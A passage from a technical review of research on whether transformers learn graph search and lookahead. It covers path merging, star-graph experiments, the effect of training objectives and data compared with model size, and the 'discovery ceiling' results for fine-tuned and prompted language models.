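The last two networks were close to guessing, yet most of the problems still counted as explained. Evidently, information about the whole correct path can reach the final token without the network answering correctly. Path merging is still the most likely explanation for the networks that do answer correctly, because the merges affect their output and these networks have no obvious shortcut. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some problems.

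The traces help explain why training on lookaheads up to 12 did not generalize to a lookahead of 20. A merge extends a vertex's set the most when it joins the largest sets available at that layer, but only about 65% to 86% of merges did so in the networks trained on balanced graphs. These problems required fewer than six layers, so training did not require the networks to use every layer fully. A network can therefore have enough layers for longer paths without having learned to use them fully.

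### Is path merging search?

Path merging can run forward or backward. In the graph from the introduction, A leads to B and C, and the goal H lies beyond C. A network working forward would record that C leads to H, while one working backward would record that H can be reached from C.

Saparov and colleagues examined 100 problems with a lookahead of nine. In the first two layers of the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, each vertex on the path mostly took information from the vertex one step before it. The distance grew to two steps in the third layer and four in the fourth. This network appears to work backward from the goal. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 seemed to work backward in some layers and forward in others. The researchers suggest that the direction may depend on the seed, although the two networks also had different training data.

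Both directions involve lookahead, but they may not both count as search. A forward network could check the sets of both B and C for the goal, which is close to evaluating two options. A backward network does not need to work out where B leads. The paper calls both directions search, but its experiments do not show that the networks compare alternatives.

### Larger graphs

In their first scaling experiment, Saparov and colleagues used networks with eight layers and a width of 16, and varied the maximum graph size from about 8 to 50 vertices. They trained 14 seeds at each size on 236 million balanced examples and counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution. As the maximum graph size increased, the share of successful runs fell towards zero, and the lowest loss among successful runs on naive test graphs rose at an increasing rate.

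The larger graphs were not necessarily too hard for the networks, since the earlier six-layer network had learned graphs of up to 41 vertices from 883 million examples. The number of updates was similar in the two experiments, about 860,000 in the first and 920,000 in the second, because the first used batches of 1,024 examples and the second used batches of 256 to save memory. Larger batches give a less noisy estimate of how to change the parameters, so they may have helped the earlier network, but the paper does not vary batch size separately.

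Larger graphs are also harder in several ways at once. They have more edges to read, more vertex names to distinguish and a higher maximum lookahead. With 49 vertices, the balanced generator spreads its examples over 24 lookaheads, compared with four for a graph with nine vertices. In the experiment, training becomes less reliable as all of these increase together, so the results do not show how much of the decline comes from the longer lookaheads.

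### Larger networks

Saparov and colleagues next fixed the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and trained networks with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, using four seeds for each. In every case the training loss fell to a plateau near 1, then dropped again if the network learned the task. Larger networks reached the plateau sooner, but the researchers found no relation between a network's size and how much training it needed to leave the plateau and solve the task.

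The loss of 1 at the plateau corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 37%, whereas guessing evenly among 31 vertices would give a loss of 3.4. A network could reach a loss of 1 by learning to name one of the start vertex's neighbours without knowing which one leads to the goal. If the networks did this, the larger ones learned the easy part of the task faster but were no faster at learning the part that requires lookahead. This is only one possible explanation, because the paper did not test what the networks knew at this stage.

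Larger networks also did not learn the task more easily when the architecture was closer to that of modern language models. In this architecture, each token can attend only to earlier ones, and the network learns the vectors for the vertex names and encodes position by rotating vectors (rotary embeddings) instead of giving each position its own entry. The networks ranged from 2.2 to 60.4 million parameters, with two seeds for each size.

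### Writing the search out

Larger graphs might be easier for a network if it could search over many forward passes. Saparov and colleagues tested this with two tasks in which the network predicts the next step from an input that includes the steps taken so far.

The first task was depth-first search. Three-layer networks learned it at every graph size tested, from 11 to 47 vertices, although larger graphs were harder. This fits Ma and Sojoudi's proof that two layers are enough for this kind of search on graphs of any size.

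The researchers then fixed the maximum graph size at 35 vertices and varied the network from 0.4 to 47.2 million parameters, taking the best of 15 seeds. The larger networks needed fewer examples, but not few enough to offset the extra computation per example. The largest network has 118 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it would have to learn from less than a hundredth of the examples to save any computation.

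The second task, called selection-inference, divides each step in two. The network first selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names one such neighbour. The researchers trained networks with 3.2 to 40.3 million parameters on graphs of up to 45 vertices, and network size again made no difference to how easily they learned. On large graphs, the networks did well at selecting a vertex but poorly at naming an unvisited neighbour.

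| Task | Maximum vertices | Parameters (millions) | Seeds per size | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next vertex, one pass | 31 | 0.9 to 60.4 | 4 | Reaches the plateau sooner, with no pattern in when it leaves |
| Next vertex, rotary embeddings | 31 | 2.2 to 60.4 | 2 | No easier to learn |
| Written depth-first search | 35 | 0.4 to 47.2 | 15 | Fewer examples but more compute |
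| Selection-inference | 45 | 3.2 to 40.3 | Not stated | No easier to learn |

The network does poorly on the last step, where it has to name an unvisited neighbour. This step requires no lookahead, since the network only has to find a suitable edge in the list and check that its end is not among the visited vertices. Some of the trouble with larger graphs must therefore have another cause, such as difficulty finding the right edge in a long list.

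The format of the training data also affected how well networks could backtrack. In a separate experiment, Saparov and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on depth-first search and tested it at different backtrack distances, which measure how far the search has gone beyond the point where it must try another branch. Accuracy was 84% at a distance of one, 56% at two and 15% at fifteen. They trained another network with blank tokens inserted at random among the visited vertices, so that the same vertex could appear in many different positions. Its accuracy stayed at or above 87% up to a distance of fifteen. However, the blank tokens did not help networks learn larger graphs.

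### How strong is the evidence against scale?

Saparov and colleagues write that their results suggest "increasing model scale will not lead to robust search abilities." The experiments support the narrower conclusion that making small transformers wider did not make this task easier to learn with the training method they used.

The main sweep increased the width of the vectors but not the number of layers. According to the theory, depth determines how far a network can look ahead, and extra width helps little once a vector can hold a set of vertices. Even the smallest networks had vectors with an entry for each vertex, so more width was unlikely to let them express a new solution. The networks probably had enough layers too. The longest lookahead in a graph of 31 vertices is 15, which takes four rounds of doubling, and the six-layer network had already handled lookaheads of 20. The sweep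 is best read as a test of whether extra width helps networks learn the solution, and within the range tested it didn't. Extra layers might have helped, even if the solution didn't require them.

The training settings may also have put the larger networks at a disadvantage. The paper gives a single learning rate, 10⁻⁵, for all its experiments. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the best value often changes with a network's width. The paper also describes its networks as having one attention head per layer and mentions no increase for the larger ones. With one head, a token can gather information using only one attention pattern in each layer, however wide its vector is.

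Retuning might not have changed the result, however. The networks of Ye and colleagues still relied on their shortcut after an extensive search over training settings. But those networks failed in a different way. They learned the shortcut quickly, while the networks of Saparov and colleagues often did not learn the training problems at all.

Four seeds per size are also too few to detect a moderate benefit when results vary so much between seeds. Even if a larger network doubled the chance of a successful run from 25% to 50%, it would have no more successes than the smaller one about a third of the time with four runs at each size. The experiments with written depth-first search used 15 seeds, so they are better able to detect such a benefit.

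### Much larger models and easier starting problems

Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might learn to search. Their largest network had 60 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest language models. They also suggest trying looped transformers, and curricula that gradually move from easy problems to harder ones.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models with the same measure of lookahead. In the hardest part of an existing benchmark, the graphs had at least 26 vertices, but their average lookahead was below two. OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path in 99% of these graphs and DeepSeek's R1 in 96%. On new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, accuracy fell abruptly once the problems became complex enough.

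These results don't settle whether size helps, because the models could write out their reasoning and differed in training as well as size. They also failed on long chains without branches, which can be solved without search by following edges. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show where today's models would begin to fail.

Curricula have some theoretical support. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an agent that explores a tree one move at a time. Training starts on trees of depth one and moves to depth two once the agent succeeds often enough. After the first stage, the agent still fails on deeper trees because it does not reliably go back up when it has tried every branch below a vertex. The second stage changes only the part of the network that needs to learn this, and the resulting method extends to deeper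 trees. The result concerns search written out over many moves, so it doesn't show that a curriculum would help a network to search in a single pass. The balanced generator already mixes easy and hard problems, but in the same proportions throughout training.

### When the graph is stored in the weights

In all the experiments so far, each input lists the edges of a new graph. A language model also has to reason about facts it learned in training that the prompt does not mention. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, studied a simple version of this problem. They chose one graph and trained a transformer on pairs of its vertices, each labeled with whether a path leads from the first to the second. The input contains only the names of the two vertices, so the network must store what it knows about the graph in its parameters. They tested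 it on pairs left out of training.

They compared grid graphs with graphs made of several separate chains. In a grid graph, each vertex has one or more coordinates, and edges lead to the next position along each coordinate. A path leads from one vertex to another exactly when no coordinate is lower at the second vertex. A network that learns the coordinates can therefore tell whether a path exists by comparing the two positions, without following any edges.

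All the networks had four layers. Roy and Saparov varied the size of the vector for each vertex name from 32 to 1,024 and ran ten seeds for each setting. The networks had from about 0.1 million to 27 million parameters, excluding the vertex vectors. I calculated this range as before, but adjusted for these networks' narrower feed-forward stage.

On a two-dimensional grid of 100 vertices, accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% as the networks got larger. On ten separate chains with 100 vertices in total, larger networks learned the training pairs almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new pairs did not improve and their test loss rose. With 15 or 20 chains, increasing the vector size from 256 to 1,024 did not help either. With one chain or five, networks with vectors of size 256 already scored close to 100%.

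Making the graph larger improved accuracy more than making the network larger. With ten chains and a vector size of 256, accuracy was near 60% for 50 vertices and 80% for 100, but close to 100% for 200, 400 and 800. The scores for 50 and 100 vertices are worse than they look, because at least two thirds of the test pairs have no path from the first vertex to the second, so always answering no would score at least 67%. Grids with more dimensions showed a similar pattern. Networks did much worse on a five-dimensional grid of 100 vertices than on a one-dimensional grid of the same size. Increasing the vector size helped little, but increasing the grid to 400 vertices brought accuracy much closer to 100%.

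Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to geometry. They argue that separate chains are harder to represent with a few coordinates in which connected vertices are easy to recognize. Yet two coordinates are enough for any number of chains. Here are positions for the chains U → V → W and X → Y → Z:

| Vertex | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 4 |
| V | 2 | 5 |
| W | 3 | 6 |
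| X | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 6 | 3 |

Both coordinates increase along each chain. From any node in one chain to any node in the other, one coordinate rises and the other falls, so the rule for grids correctly finds no path between them. A suitable representation therefore exists, but it is unclear why training does not find it.

The number of connected pairs may be a better explanation. A 10 × 10 grid has 2,925 of them, while ten chains of ten vertices have only 450, including those set aside for testing. Ten chains of 40 vertices have 7,800, and the networks generalized well on them. Roy and Saparov suggest that longer chains help because they provide more examples of connected pairs. With too few examples, a larger network may memorize the training pairs more easily. Larger networks do perform better on grids, but this could be entirely because they learn better coordinates, which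 would let them answer without any search.

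## Star graphs: the training objective compared with model size

Saparov and colleagues found that changing the training data could matter more than enlarging the network. Results on a simpler task, the star graph, show that changing the training objective can matter more too. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the task and reported that two transformers scored no better than chance on it, although one had about 33 times as many parameters as the other. It was unclear whether such failures came from the network or from the way it learns. Later researchers got small networks to solve star graphs by changing what the networks had to predict or which graphs they trained on.

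### Why only the first move is hard

Here is a star graph with three branches of three vertices:

```
      ┌→ 12 →  3 → 25
  7 ──┼→ 31 → 18 →  9
      └→  5 → 44 → 20
```

The network receives the nine edges in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal, which is always the end of a branch. If the goal is 9, the network must write the path 7, 31, 18, 9. Each new graph has the same shape but different vertex names.

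The first move requires lookahead because 12, 31 and 5 all look alike from the center. After that, each vertex has only one outgoing edge, so the network just has to find it in the list. A network that picks the first move at random and then follows the edges gets the whole path right a third of the time, or 1/d of the time with d branches.

Working backward from the goal requires no choices. Only 18 leads to 9, and only 31 leads to 18, so two lookups are enough to identify the first move. As with the earlier graph tasks, success in a single pass is therefore evidence of lookahead, but not necessarily of search.

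### How next-token training hides the problem

Language models usually learn by next-token prediction. During training, the network receives the correct answer up to each position and learns to predict the next token. In the example, it learns to predict 31 after 7, then 18 after 7, 31, and finally 9 after 7, 31, 18.

The network sees the correct earlier vertices, so it can predict 18 by looking up the edge that starts at 31. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, only the prediction of 31 can still train it to work backward from the goal.

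That prediction is hard to learn by itself, for much the same reason that Abbe and colleagues' cycle task is hard to learn. A network that can step from 9 to 18 but not from 18 to 31 still has to guess the first move.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the difficulty could grow exponentially with the length of the branches. With ten candidate operations for each lookup, a branch of four vertices takes three lookups and has 1,000 possible combinations, while a branch of 19 takes 18 lookups and has 10¹⁸. If only the correct combination improves the prediction, training has to find it by trial and error. But the researchers acknowledge that a network that tends to repeat one operation would have only ten possibilities to try in this example, and that parallel methods such as path doubling might also be easier to learn.

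### Two sizes and three ways of training

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a transformer they call GPT-Mini from scratch, with 12 layers of width 384. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an existing language model with 36 layers of width 1,280. The formula from the introduction gives about 21 million parameters for GPT-Mini and 708 million for GPT-2 Large. For each graph shape, they trained on 200,000 examples with vertex names drawn from 100 numbers, and tested on new graphs of the same shape.

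They compared standard training with two alternatives. In one, the network writes the path in reverse, starting from the goal. In the other, identical blank tokens replace the hints in both training and testing, so the network must find the whole path from the graph alone. The table shows how often each network got the complete path right. Branch lengths exclude the center, which the papers count.

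| Branches × vertices | Chance | Standard, GPT-Mini | Standard, GPT-2 Large | No hints, GPT-Mini | No hints, GPT-2 Large | Reversed, GPT-Mini | Reversed, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 50% | 50% | 49% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 × 19 | 50% | 49% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 × 4 | 20% | 19% | 19% | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 × 4 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
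| 20 × 4 | 5% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With standard training, neither transformer beat chance on any shape. Nor did Mamba, a recurrent network, so the failure is not specific to transformers.

Two further tests support the explanation based on hints. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbor of the center as the first move, the networks almost always followed that branch to its end, even if the goal was elsewhere, except on graphs with 20 branches, where they struggled to fit even the training data. The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first move, and it still scored at chance. The first move is therefore already hard to learn on its own, and the cheat removes the help that the rest of the path could have given.

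Reversing the path makes every step a single lookup. Success on the reversed path shows that the networks can learn this lookup, but because they write out the intermediate vertices, it doesn't show that they can look several steps ahead in one pass.

Training without hints is a better test of lookahead, because the network must work back to 31 internally before it writes anything. The network also learns more easily this way than from the first move alone, because it can first learn to predict 18, which is one lookup from the goal, and then build on that to predict 31. On graphs with five branches, GPT-2 Large did learn the later vertices before the earlier ones.

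Size may matter once the objective rewards working backward. Without hints, GPT-2 Large solved graphs with five and ten branches, while GPT-Mini failed on both. But GPT-2 Large had been pretrained on a large amount of text, so size may not explain the difference.

### Other objectives at a similar size

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Their transformer has the same number of layers and width as GPT-Mini, and they again used 200,000 training graphs with 100 possible names. They kept next-token prediction, including the hints, but added a second objective. A small auxiliary network takes the transformer's final vector at one position and the correct next token, and predicts the final vector at the next position.

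The auxiliary network does not receive the list of edges. To predict well from the center, it needs a vector that already contains information about what comes after 31. The added objective therefore encourages the transformer to compute later vertices early. The auxiliary network is unnecessary after training, so the transformer solves the test problems without extra parameters.

Across five seeds, this method stayed close to 100% accuracy on graphs with two branches of nine vertices, five branches of four, and seven branches of six. No other method in the comparison, including two that predict several tokens ahead, did so on all three. Two of the other methods had done better in earlier papers, which used only 50 vertex names and generated new graphs for every batch. Teoh and colleagues attribute the difference from those earlier results to this difference in data.

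A network can also learn to predict tokens in no fixed order. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, hid a random share of the tokens in each example and trained a network to restore them from the rest. If 31 is missing but 18 is visible, the network can find 31 with one lookup. If both are missing, it needs two. The objective therefore produces easier and harder versions of the same problem. Networks trained this way reached 100% accuracy on star graphs with two branches, compared with 50% for next-token prediction and 49% when reversed copies of the sequences were added. The researchers used a different architecture for the new objective, but found consistent results when they used that architecture for all the objectives.

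Such objectives do not always train reliably. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) uses a similar method on graphs with five branches. The method reached near-perfect accuracy while next-token prediction stayed at 20%, but its training was unstable across eight seeds.

These methods may succeed because they lead the network to work backward from the goal. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a two-layer transformer on a very small star graph. The transformer learned to work this way when it was trained to predict several future tokens, although it still produced its answer one token at a time.

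### Changing the graphs instead

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) used a much smaller transformer, with eight layers of width 64 and about 0.4 million parameters. It trained on 100 million newly generated graphs, 500 times as many as in the original experiments. With standard training, the model still failed on graphs with two branches of four vertices, so a shortage of examples does not explain the failure.

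Frydenlund then changed the training in several ways. Each change in the table below produced some runs with over 95% accuracy on small star graphs.

| Change in training | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| Remove or corrupt some hints | Predict 18 without seeing 31 |
| Rank future vertices | At 7, rank 31 above 18, 18 above 9, and all three above the rest |
| Vary the goal | Sometimes make 18 the goal instead of 9 |
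| Mix branch lengths | Include graphs with shorter branches |
| Train on trees | Add side branches that the network must write out before reaching the goal |

According to Frydenlund, these changes work because they break the problem into easier parts. Varying the goal or the branch lengths leaves all the hints in place, so the network can still learn the cheat, but it also learns the first move. The hints are therefore only part of the problem, and the original training data also lack easier problems from which the network could learn to work backward. This helps explain why Saparov and colleagues succeeded with networks that predicted only the next vertex, since their star graphs varied in both the number and length of branches.

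None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the graphs grew. More layers might have helped, because eight layers can trace branches of four or six vertices one edge at a time but need a faster method, such as path doubling, for the longer branches. Frydenlund did not run a sweep over network size to test this.

Another experiment suggests that choosing a branch is not the main difficulty. Before writing the path, the network had to list the first vertex of each branch together with its end. In the example, it would have to match 12 with 25, 31 with 9, and 5 with 20. The networks learned which vertices were first vertices and which were ends, but only 4 of 80 runs learned to match them. Matching them requires following each branch but not choosing between branches. Frydenlund therefore argues that star graphs are a poor test of planning methods.

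### What a sweep over size can miss

If Bachmann and Nagarajan had tried only standard training, their results would have suggested that transformers either could not solve the task or needed to be much larger than GPT-2 Large. Teoh and colleagues showed that a network the size of GPT-Mini is large enough, at least for graphs with up to seven branches of six vertices. When every network in a sweep fails, the cause may be the training signal rather than the architecture.

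The choice of objective can also change the apparent effect of size. GPT-2 Large had almost no advantage over GPT-Mini with standard training, but it had a large advantage on some graphs when both were trained without hints. A sweep with only one objective could miss a benefit of scale that appears under another. This remains a concern for larger models, although Xu and colleagues have since extended the star-graph tests to GPT-5.4.

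An experimenter can check for this by mixing in easier problems or by training the smallest network in a sweep with a different objective. If the network fails again under the new objective, the cause will still be unclear, because the new training signal may also be inadequate.

### How far the result extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the star graph to make next-token training fail. They suggest that a similar failure could affect story writing, where an author may need to plan a later twist before writing the opening. They did not test this, and say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text.

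Next-token training can succeed on a star graph if the graph never changes. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to memorize the edges of a single graph with up to 50,000 vertices, and used 75% of its branches to train them to name the first vertex on the path to a given goal. On the remaining branches, the networks named the correct first vertex with up to 100% accuracy, although training had never included those paths as a whole. The networks had learned similar vectors for vertices on the same branch, so they could pick the neighbor of the center whose vector best matched the goal's. This avoids tracing the path step by step, much as learning coordinates does in Roy and Saparov's grid graphs.

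Changing the objective can help on other tasks that require lookahead. Teoh and colleagues tested their method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the network must combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Their method reached 59% accuracy, compared with 33% for next-token prediction. The gain was much smaller for language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on ordinary text, whose average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 59.2%. Those benchmarks mostly test language, common sense and science knowledge, so better lookahead would probably not raise the scores much.

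## Star graphs with one fixed difficulty

Several of the changes that made star graphs learnable gave the network easier problems to start from. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu and colleagues instead trained each model on star graphs with branches of one fixed length, and looked for the greatest length it could learn. A small transformer trained from scratch managed branches of three vertices, and the best fine-tuned language models managed five. They conclude that massive scaling alone does little to help models discover longer plans. Larger models did learn longer branches in their experiments, though, and other work suggests that adding easier problems to the training data would raise the limit.

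### One branch length per model

Xu and colleagues call the length of the branches, counted in steps from the center to the goal, the planning depth, m. It is unrelated to the number of layers. The star graph in the previous section, with the path 7, 31, 18, 9, has m = 3. For star graphs, m equals the lookahead L defined in the introduction. The number of branches, k, was 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, and the researchers trained and tested a separate copy of each model on each combination of m and k.

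The model receives the shuffled edges, the center and the goal, and must immediately output the first vertex on the correct branch. Training scores only this answer, so the model never receives the hints that Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks used as a shortcut. It also never trains on graphs with shorter branches.

A model that guesses among the center's neighbours is right 1/k of the time. To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, Xu and colleagues rescale accuracy as

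skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. The discovery ceiling is the greatest m that a model learns when it trains only on problems of that depth.

### A small network stops at three steps

The network trained from scratch had eight layers of width 128, one attention head per layer and 1.6 million parameters. Its skill was 1.00 at m = 3 for every branch count from two to five, but never above 0.03 at m = 4.

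Xu and colleagues then changed one dimension at a time. They tried 16 and 32 layers; two, four and eight heads; and widths of 256 and 512. Every version failed at m = 4, including the widest, which had about 25 million parameters by the formula from the introduction. A lack of layers was probably not the problem, because eight layers are enough to trace four steps at one edge per layer, and Ma and Sojoudi's construction can search much further ahead with eight.

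Some of the larger versions did worse at m = 3. With eight heads, skill fell to 0.75 for three branches and about 0 for five. The network with a width of 512 also failed on five branches. The other training settings, including the learning rate, stayed the same and may not have suited the larger versions.

With ten branches, the small network failed at m = 3 too, but for a different reason. It did worse than guessing among the center's neighbours. At m = 4 with ten branches, several versions had a skill of −0.08, or an accuracy of about 3%, close to the 2.4% expected from naming any of the graph's 41 vertices at random. These networks had not learned to pick a neighbour of the center, which requires no lookahead.

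### Two stages of learning

Accuracy on new graphs changes in two stages during training. It first rises to 1/k as the network learns to output one of the center's neighbours, which takes longer when there are more branches. It then either jumps to nearly 100% or stays at 1/k. The plateau in the training runs of Saparov and colleagues may be this first stage.

When the small network fails, its loss keeps falling on the training graphs but rises on new ones, because it is memorizing the training graphs. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), this is easy to do because there are so many possible graphs that any training set contains accidental patterns that link a graph and goal to the right answer but don't hold for new graphs.

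Xu and colleagues also examined what the final token attends to in successful networks. With four or five branches, it attends to the goal in the early layers and to edges progressively closer to the center in later ones, which suggests that the network works backward from the goal without comparing branches. With two branches, this pattern is absent, and the network could instead follow one branch and choose the other if the goal isn't there. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not alter the attention to see whether the answer changed.

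### Larger models learn one or two more steps

Xu and colleagues next fine-tuned language models on the same task. The table lists the numbers of branches each model learned. Skill was at least 0.96 for every success and at most 0.08 for every failure.

| Model | Training graphs | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | None | Not tested | Not tested |
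| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | All | None | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | All | All | None | Not tested |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | All | 3, 4, 5, 10 | None | Not tested |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | All | All | 4, 5 | None |
| GPT-4o | 100 | All | All | 2, 3, 5, 10 | None |

Increasing model size helped with additional branches before it helped with longer ones. Qwen 2.5-7B, which has over 4,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer, learned graphs with ten branches at m = 3 but had the same discovery ceiling. The total number of vertices does not explain this, because GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of six vertices (13 in total) but learned graphs with ten branches of three (31 in total).

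In both Qwen families, a model with about four times the parameters had a discovery ceiling one step higher. Qwen 3-8B also matched the ceiling of Qwen 2.5-32B, so changes between the two generations raised the ceiling about as much as quadrupling the size did. These are only two size comparisons, and because the larger models differ in both depth and width, the comparisons do not show which matters.

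### Carrying out a method is easier than finding it

A model that learned to handle five steps could often handle more. For each model, Xu and colleagues took the version trained on the hardest graphs it had learned and tested it on branches of three to ten vertices. The models were nearly perfect on branches no longer than those in training. Qwen 3-32B, trained on five steps, still beat chance at eight. The paper's abstract gives eight as the maximum for any model, although its main text reports nine for GPT-4o.

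Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o therefore did better than chance at six steps after training on five, but learned nothing useful when trained directly on six. This is strong evidence that the discovery ceiling reflects what training can find, not what the models can compute. However, the models had not mastered eight steps, because beating chance is a much lower standard than the near-perfect scores that define the discovery ceiling.

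The wrong answers also suggest that the models work backward. Fine-tuned models often named a vertex on the correct branch that was too far from the center. In the example, they would answer 18 instead of 31. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. A model that starts at the goal and takes too few steps back would make this mistake. Models that had reached only the first stage of learning never made it. It accounted for a smaller share of more capable models' errors, perhaps because those models had learned several methods at once.

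An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a model that can repeat the same computation might extend a method further. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) finds tentative evidence of this in models that produce a series of internal vectors before they answer. One design seems to search forward, covering more than one step with each vector, which may help it with longer chains.

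### Teaching the method in writing

Writing the path backward makes the task easy here too. For goal 9 in the example, the model writes 9, 18, 31, where the last vertex is the answer. The fine-tuned Qwen models learned to do this in about 20 updates and were nearly perfect even on branches of 20 vertices. The small transformer, trained the same way, learned 22 of 25 combinations of branch length and number of branches. Two of its three failures were on graphs with ten branches.

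Xu and colleagues then tried to turn the written steps into internal ones. They trained the small transformer on the full backward path, then removed the written vertices one at a time, beginning with the first. The target changed from 9, 18, 31 to 18, 31 and finally to 31 alone, so the network had to work out more of the path before writing anything.

With two branches, this raised the greatest depth the network learned from three steps to six. Eight layers of width 128 can therefore handle six steps on these graphs, so their failure at four was not due to a lack of capacity. With three or more branches, the procedure brought no improvement beyond m = 3.

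The researchers attribute this remaining limit to the network's capacity, but the gradual removal of the written steps may instead have damaged what the network had already learned. With two branches of seven vertices, skill was −1.00, which means that every answer was wrong. A network that only lacked the capacity to trace seven steps could still name a neighbour of the center and be right half the time.

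### Luck, data and training time

At the edge of each model's range, success varied irregularly with the number of branches. Qwen 3-32B learned five steps with four or five branches but not with two, three or ten. GPT-4o failed only with four. Qwen 3-8B learned four steps with every number of branches except two, which makes the smallest graph. The failures don't cluster at high numbers of branches, as they would if more branches made the problem harder. They more likely come from chance differences between training runs, such as which examples a model saw and in what order.

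Results from other star-graph experiments also vary widely between runs. Frydenlund found that the number of examples a network needed differed greatly between seeds. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* attributes its mix of successes and failures to the initial parameters and chance.

The discovery ceiling may therefore be a sharp fall in the probability of success rather than a fixed limit. Each language model had only five runs at each depth, one for each number of branches. If each run at m = 6 had a 45% chance of success, all five would fail about 5% of the time. The evidence for the small network is stronger. Its eight versions failed in all 32 runs at m = 4, excluding the graphs with ten branches. If each of those runs had a 9% chance of success, all 32 would fail about 5% of the time.

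The larger models also received much less training. The small transformer trained on its 100,000 graphs 500 times, in about 49,000 updates. The 7B and 8B models trained on 10,000 graphs once (about 310 updates, based on batch size), the 32B models on 2,000 once (about 250), and GPT-4o on 100 ten times (about 1,000). The 32B models got further than the smaller Qwen models with a fifth of the data, so the comparison may understate the benefit of size. Their ceilings might also rise with longer training.

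Xu and colleagues think more data might help but is unlikely to be enough, partly because performance falls so abruptly from perfect to chance. But successful runs also stay at chance until accuracy suddenly jumps, so a run stopped shortly before the jump looks the same as one that would never succeed.

GPT-4o already did better than chance at four steps before it was fine-tuned on 100 examples. Fine-tuning may have made it use an existing ability more reliably rather than teaching it a new method, while the small transformer had to learn a method from scratch.

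### GPT-5.4 was only prompted

OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it with prompts that told it to answer immediately. The prompts included either no examples (zero-shot) or three solved examples with the same number and length of branches (few-shot). Each test used 100 graphs. The table shows the average skill across the five branch counts.

| Model and prompt | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
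|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, few-shot | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Xu and colleagues credit a prompted model with a planning depth if it beats chance at that depth for at least one number of branches, at a significance level of 0.00001. By this measure, GPT-5.4 reaches five steps zero-shot and seven few-shot. GPT-4o reaches four zero-shot, so they describe GPT-5.4 as only one step ahead.

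This understates the improvement. At five steps, average skill rose from 0.01 to 0.46 without examples and from 0.07 to 0.82 with them. At six steps without examples, GPT-5.4 answered 25 of 100 questions correctly with ten branches, one short of the 26 it needed to pass. Across all five numbers of branches, its scores correspond to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with the 138 expected from guessing. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, so GPT-5.4 has some ability to look six steps ahead without examples.

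The figures of five and seven measure what GPT-5.4 can already do when it has to answer immediately. They are not discovery ceilings, because the model never trained on the task. If it gained as much from fine-tuning as GPT-4o did, its discovery ceiling could be higher than five. The tested version dates from March 2026, so the results don't show where newer models would fail. They also don't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 differ in more than their number of parameters.

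### Why mixed difficulty helps

The small network's failure at four steps seems to conflict with the results of Saparov and colleagues, whose six-layer network looked 20 steps ahead on balanced graphs. Two obvious differences are the amount of training data and whether it mixed difficulties. Frydenlund's experiments help separate the effects of these two differences because they use new graphs throughout training and include both fixed and mixed branch lengths.

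| Experiment | Branch lengths in training | Graphs | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 4 | 100,000 | 500 | Failed with every number of branches |
| Frydenlund | 4 | 100 million | 1 | Failed in all 20 runs |
| Frydenlund | 1 to 4 | 100 million | 1 | Succeeded in every run |
| Saparov and colleagues | Balanced graphs, lookahead up to 20 | 883 million | 1 | At least 96% accuracy at each lookahead tested |

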